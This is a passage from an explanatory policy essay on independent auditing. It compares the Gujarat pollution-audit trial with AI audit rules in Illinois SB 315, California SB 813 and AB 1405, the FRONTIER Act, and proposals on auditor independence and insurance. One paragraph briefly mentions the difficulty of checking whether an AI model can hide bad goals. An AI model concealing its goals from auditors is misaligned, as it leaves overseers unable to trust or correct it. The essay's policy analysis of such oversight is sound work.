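False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent, to roughly 6 per cent. About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

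In the first year, 9 of 42 audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at once, as did 15 of 34 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets of rules and found that they were more truthful under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all four. Some evidence from outside the randomised comparison suggests that accuracy pay helped by itself. Duflo and colleagues also give reasons to think that the changes depend on each other. Without checks, an auditor could take both the higher pay and a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the checks. An auditor assigned at random would still skip measurements if the fee did not cover them.

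The trial has other limits. Roughly a quarter to a third of plants filed no audit report in a given year, at similar rates under both sets of rules, so the findings about honesty apply only to plants that filed. The researchers also raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the trial did not show whether plants would tolerate a levy to fund it. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not hold in other industries.

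Some AI safety findings are harder to check than pollution readings. A second team could repeat the coding assistant's forty hacking exercises and compare scores, but it could not measure in the same way whether a model can hide bad goals. METR and Anthropic still disagreed about that after weeks of correspondence. Paying auditors for accuracy would be even riskier. Without a true answer to compare with, a regulator could only reward auditors for agreeing with a second panel, which would encourage them to guess what that panel would say.

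### What Illinois will require from 2028

Three state laws passed in 2026 deal with audits of AI companies. Illinois requires the largest developers to have an annual audit from 2028. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, the similar laws in California and New York do not require one. California also passed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary scheme for recognising expert auditors, and AB 1405, which regulates who may sell audits.

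| | Gujarat trial | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | Researchers, at random | Developer | Developer, if it wants an audit |
| Who pays | Central pool | Developer, whatever the findings | Developer may pay, whatever the findings |
| What the auditor may see | The plant and its emissions | All materials "reasonably necessary" | Whatever the developer agrees to show |
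| Who repeats the work | Engineering colleges, for one reading in five | No one | No one |
| Who gets the findings | Plant and regulator | Developer, officials and public, with redactions | No duty to publish them |

The Illinois bill passed the House by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies the audit duty to companies that train the most computationally demanding models and earn over $500 million a year. The company hires the auditor, whose fee may not depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, but the law does not define "financial interest".

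The rule on fees prevents the most direct way of buying a favourable report, but the company can still hire a different auditor next year. Suppose an audit earns a firm $2 million a year and the firm hopes for four more years of work. If a critical report would cut its chance of keeping the client from 90 to 50 per cent, the report would cost the firm an expected $3.2 million in future fees (0.4 × $8 million), even though this year's fee is safe. Illinois does not limit how many consecutive years a company may use the same auditor, though Gujarat had such a limit and its audits were still unreliable.

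Illinois law gives auditors much better access than the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had. Auditors may see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law, though the company may make them read on its premises and restrict their notes. The law refers to "materials" but does not expressly entitle auditors to interview staff, as METR did to try to check Anthropic's written answers.

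The auditor's task is also narrower than reviewing a safety case. The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied with its legal duties, which include following a safety framework that the company wrote. For the coding assistant, an auditor could confirm that the company ran the forty exercises it had promised without asking whether they were easier than real attacks. But the same section of the law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, so a determined auditor could examine whether the company's public claims match its evidence.

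Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. State officials may ask for access to the report, which the company may redact on the same grounds. A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The $1 million maximum is at most 0.2 per cent of any covered company's annual revenue.

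An auditor's employee who disagrees with her team has no guaranteed way to say so. The report must name the people who worked on the audit and describe their conflicts of interest, but only the lead auditor has to sign it, and the law does not require it to include minority opinions. If she records her doubts in working papers that later reach state officials, the public cannot obtain those papers through a freedom-of-information request.

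The law's main whistleblower section protects safety staff at the AI companies. According to LegiScan's summary, the bill also amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect people who disclose violations in good faith. That change may protect an auditor's employee who reports that a developer broke the law, but probably not one who only thinks her lead auditor was too lenient.

### California regulates the auditors

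SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating auditors with proven expertise in judging AI risks as "independent verification organizations". A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill called them "effectively super-auditors". According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an auditor must reach its conclusions free of the developer's control, and the agency must write procedures for suspending auditors with conflicts of interest or poor standards. The developer may pay the auditor market rates if the fee does not depend on the findings.

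No developer has to use one of these auditors. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. The auditors must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report on their methods and any changes in funding that affect their independence, but the law does not require them to disclose what they found at any company. It also does not give the auditors' staff a way to record disagreement.

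A developer might still pay for an audit because it could help in court. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though it does not decide the case. The developer therefore has a reason to look for an auditor likely to write a favourable report.

AB 1405 is closer to a licensing law. According to the official digest on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only auditors on a state registry may sell the AI audits the law covers. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules. The digest describes no new right of access to a developer's files and no change in who chooses or pays the auditor. The auditor gives its report to the company it audited, while the state publishes information about the auditor.

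The law forbids auditors from punishing employees for certain kinds of whistleblowing, which makes it the clearest of the three laws on protecting auditors' own staff. It also bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would have extended this ban for 12 months after the audit. The final digest contains no such period, so an auditor may be able to write a favorable report and join the company soon afterwards.

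### A voluntary accord and a bill in Congress

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so each company agrees the terms of any independent assessment with its assessors. OpenAI's contracts with its embedded assessors, for example, let the company request redactions and limit which employees the assessors may meet. When assessment is voluntary, a company can legally decline to renew an assessor's contract.

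Congress was considering a binding version, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the bill would make the largest developers hire licensed verification organisations, which would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. The developers would typically choose and pay these organisations, so a federal licence alone would not remove the organisations' incentive to please their clients.

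Illinois law lets a developer comply with a federal standard instead of the state's, but only if state officials have designated the federal standard as equivalent. To qualify, it must, among other things, require independent audits at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois. This would prevent a company from using a weaker federal standard to comply with the state law. It would not protect the Illinois audits if Congress passed a law that expressly overrode them.

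### Licences, insurance and reviews that companies commission

Supporters of licensed private auditors argue that these auditors understand the technology better than a government agency does and that competition will raise their standards. Gujarat's experience gives reason to doubt the second claim. Audit firms there competed hard, but their clients wanted cheap, favourable reports, so competition drove prices below the cost of taking measurements.

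*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for making auditors independent. It would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and would standardise contracts so that companies could not shop for a favourable auditor. Anyone moving between an AI company and an audit firm, in either direction, would face a cooling-off period. Auditors would choose their own tests and criteria, and companies could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions.

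Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 to supervise the auditors of listed companies. Such a body could re-examine a sample of audits, similar to Gujarat's repeat checks. The proposal is less definite about payment, calling for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Its dozens of contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI companies and could gain from a larger market. Not every contributor endorses every claim.

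AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a danger loses its own money, so it has a strong reason to question the developer's safety case before setting the price. Suppose it covers $1 billion of damage and charges $10 million a year because it puts the chance of a full claim at 1 per cent a year. If the real chance is 3 per cent, its expected payout is $30 million a year.

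This could work well for accidents that are fairly common and lead to lawsuits. It is less convincing for the largest disasters, because an insurer can't lose more than its policy limit or its own capital, so it would charge about the same for an accident that does $1 billion of damage as for an equally likely one that does $100 billion. Insurers may also not want to cover AI risks. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests about excluding these risks from their policies.

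A third proposal lets the company choose its reviewer. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers commission outsiders to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The reviewer could be a large accounting firm, a law firm, an evaluator such as METR, or a combination. In the most ambitious version, the company would have a review every year, publish a summary and delay certain actions until it complied in key areas.

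Under the most modest version, the company would hire an accounting firm, show it mostly policies and organisation charts, announce that a review had happened and delay nothing. As with QinetiQ's part in the Nimrod safety case, outsiders would learn that the reviewer had signed something but not what it had checked. Even a modest review may have some value inside the company. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees work more carefully when they expect an audit and sometimes tell an auditor about problems they have kept from senior managers, though others may censor themselves.

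### Few people can do the work

Strict independence could rule out many of the best reviewers. Few people understand the most capable AI models well enough to challenge the scientists who built them, and many of those who do have worked for an AI company, own shares in one or hope to join one. Brundage and colleagues accept that the supply of auditors must grow quickly without losing quality, and suggest that organisations with different expertise form joint teams.

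The harm from excluding an insider depends on how many of the flaws she finds she would report. Suppose a former employee of the developer would spot a serious flaw 60 per cent of the time and a complete outsider 35 per cent. If the outsider reports every flaw she sees, the former employee is the better choice only if she would report more than about 58 per cent of the flaws she sees (35 / 60). She might well fall below that if she left on good terms and wants her old job back, but probably not if she has moved to a university for good.

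In Gujarat, though, the same audit firms reported more truthfully when the rules on assignment, pay and checking changed. A government could likewise keep the existing experts but stop AI developers from choosing and paying them. Illinois already charges large AI developers a share of the cost of administering its law. New legislation could extend that charge to cover audits, with a state agency assigning an accredited auditor to each developer. A developer could object to a particular auditor for a stated reason, such as a security risk or work for a close rival.

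Random assignment would work less well for AI audits than it did in Gujarat, where dozens of firms offered much the same service. With only a few AI auditors, each with its own speciality, a draw could send a cyberattack expert to examine a dispute about biology. Officials could instead match the auditor to the task, but a government that wanted its AI industry to grow might favour lenient auditors. Drawing at random from the few auditors qualified for each task would reduce both risks.

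Even if a state assigned METR to an audit, METR would still depend somewhat on the company. The company could not dismiss METR from the audit, but it could refuse to work with METR on the next research project.
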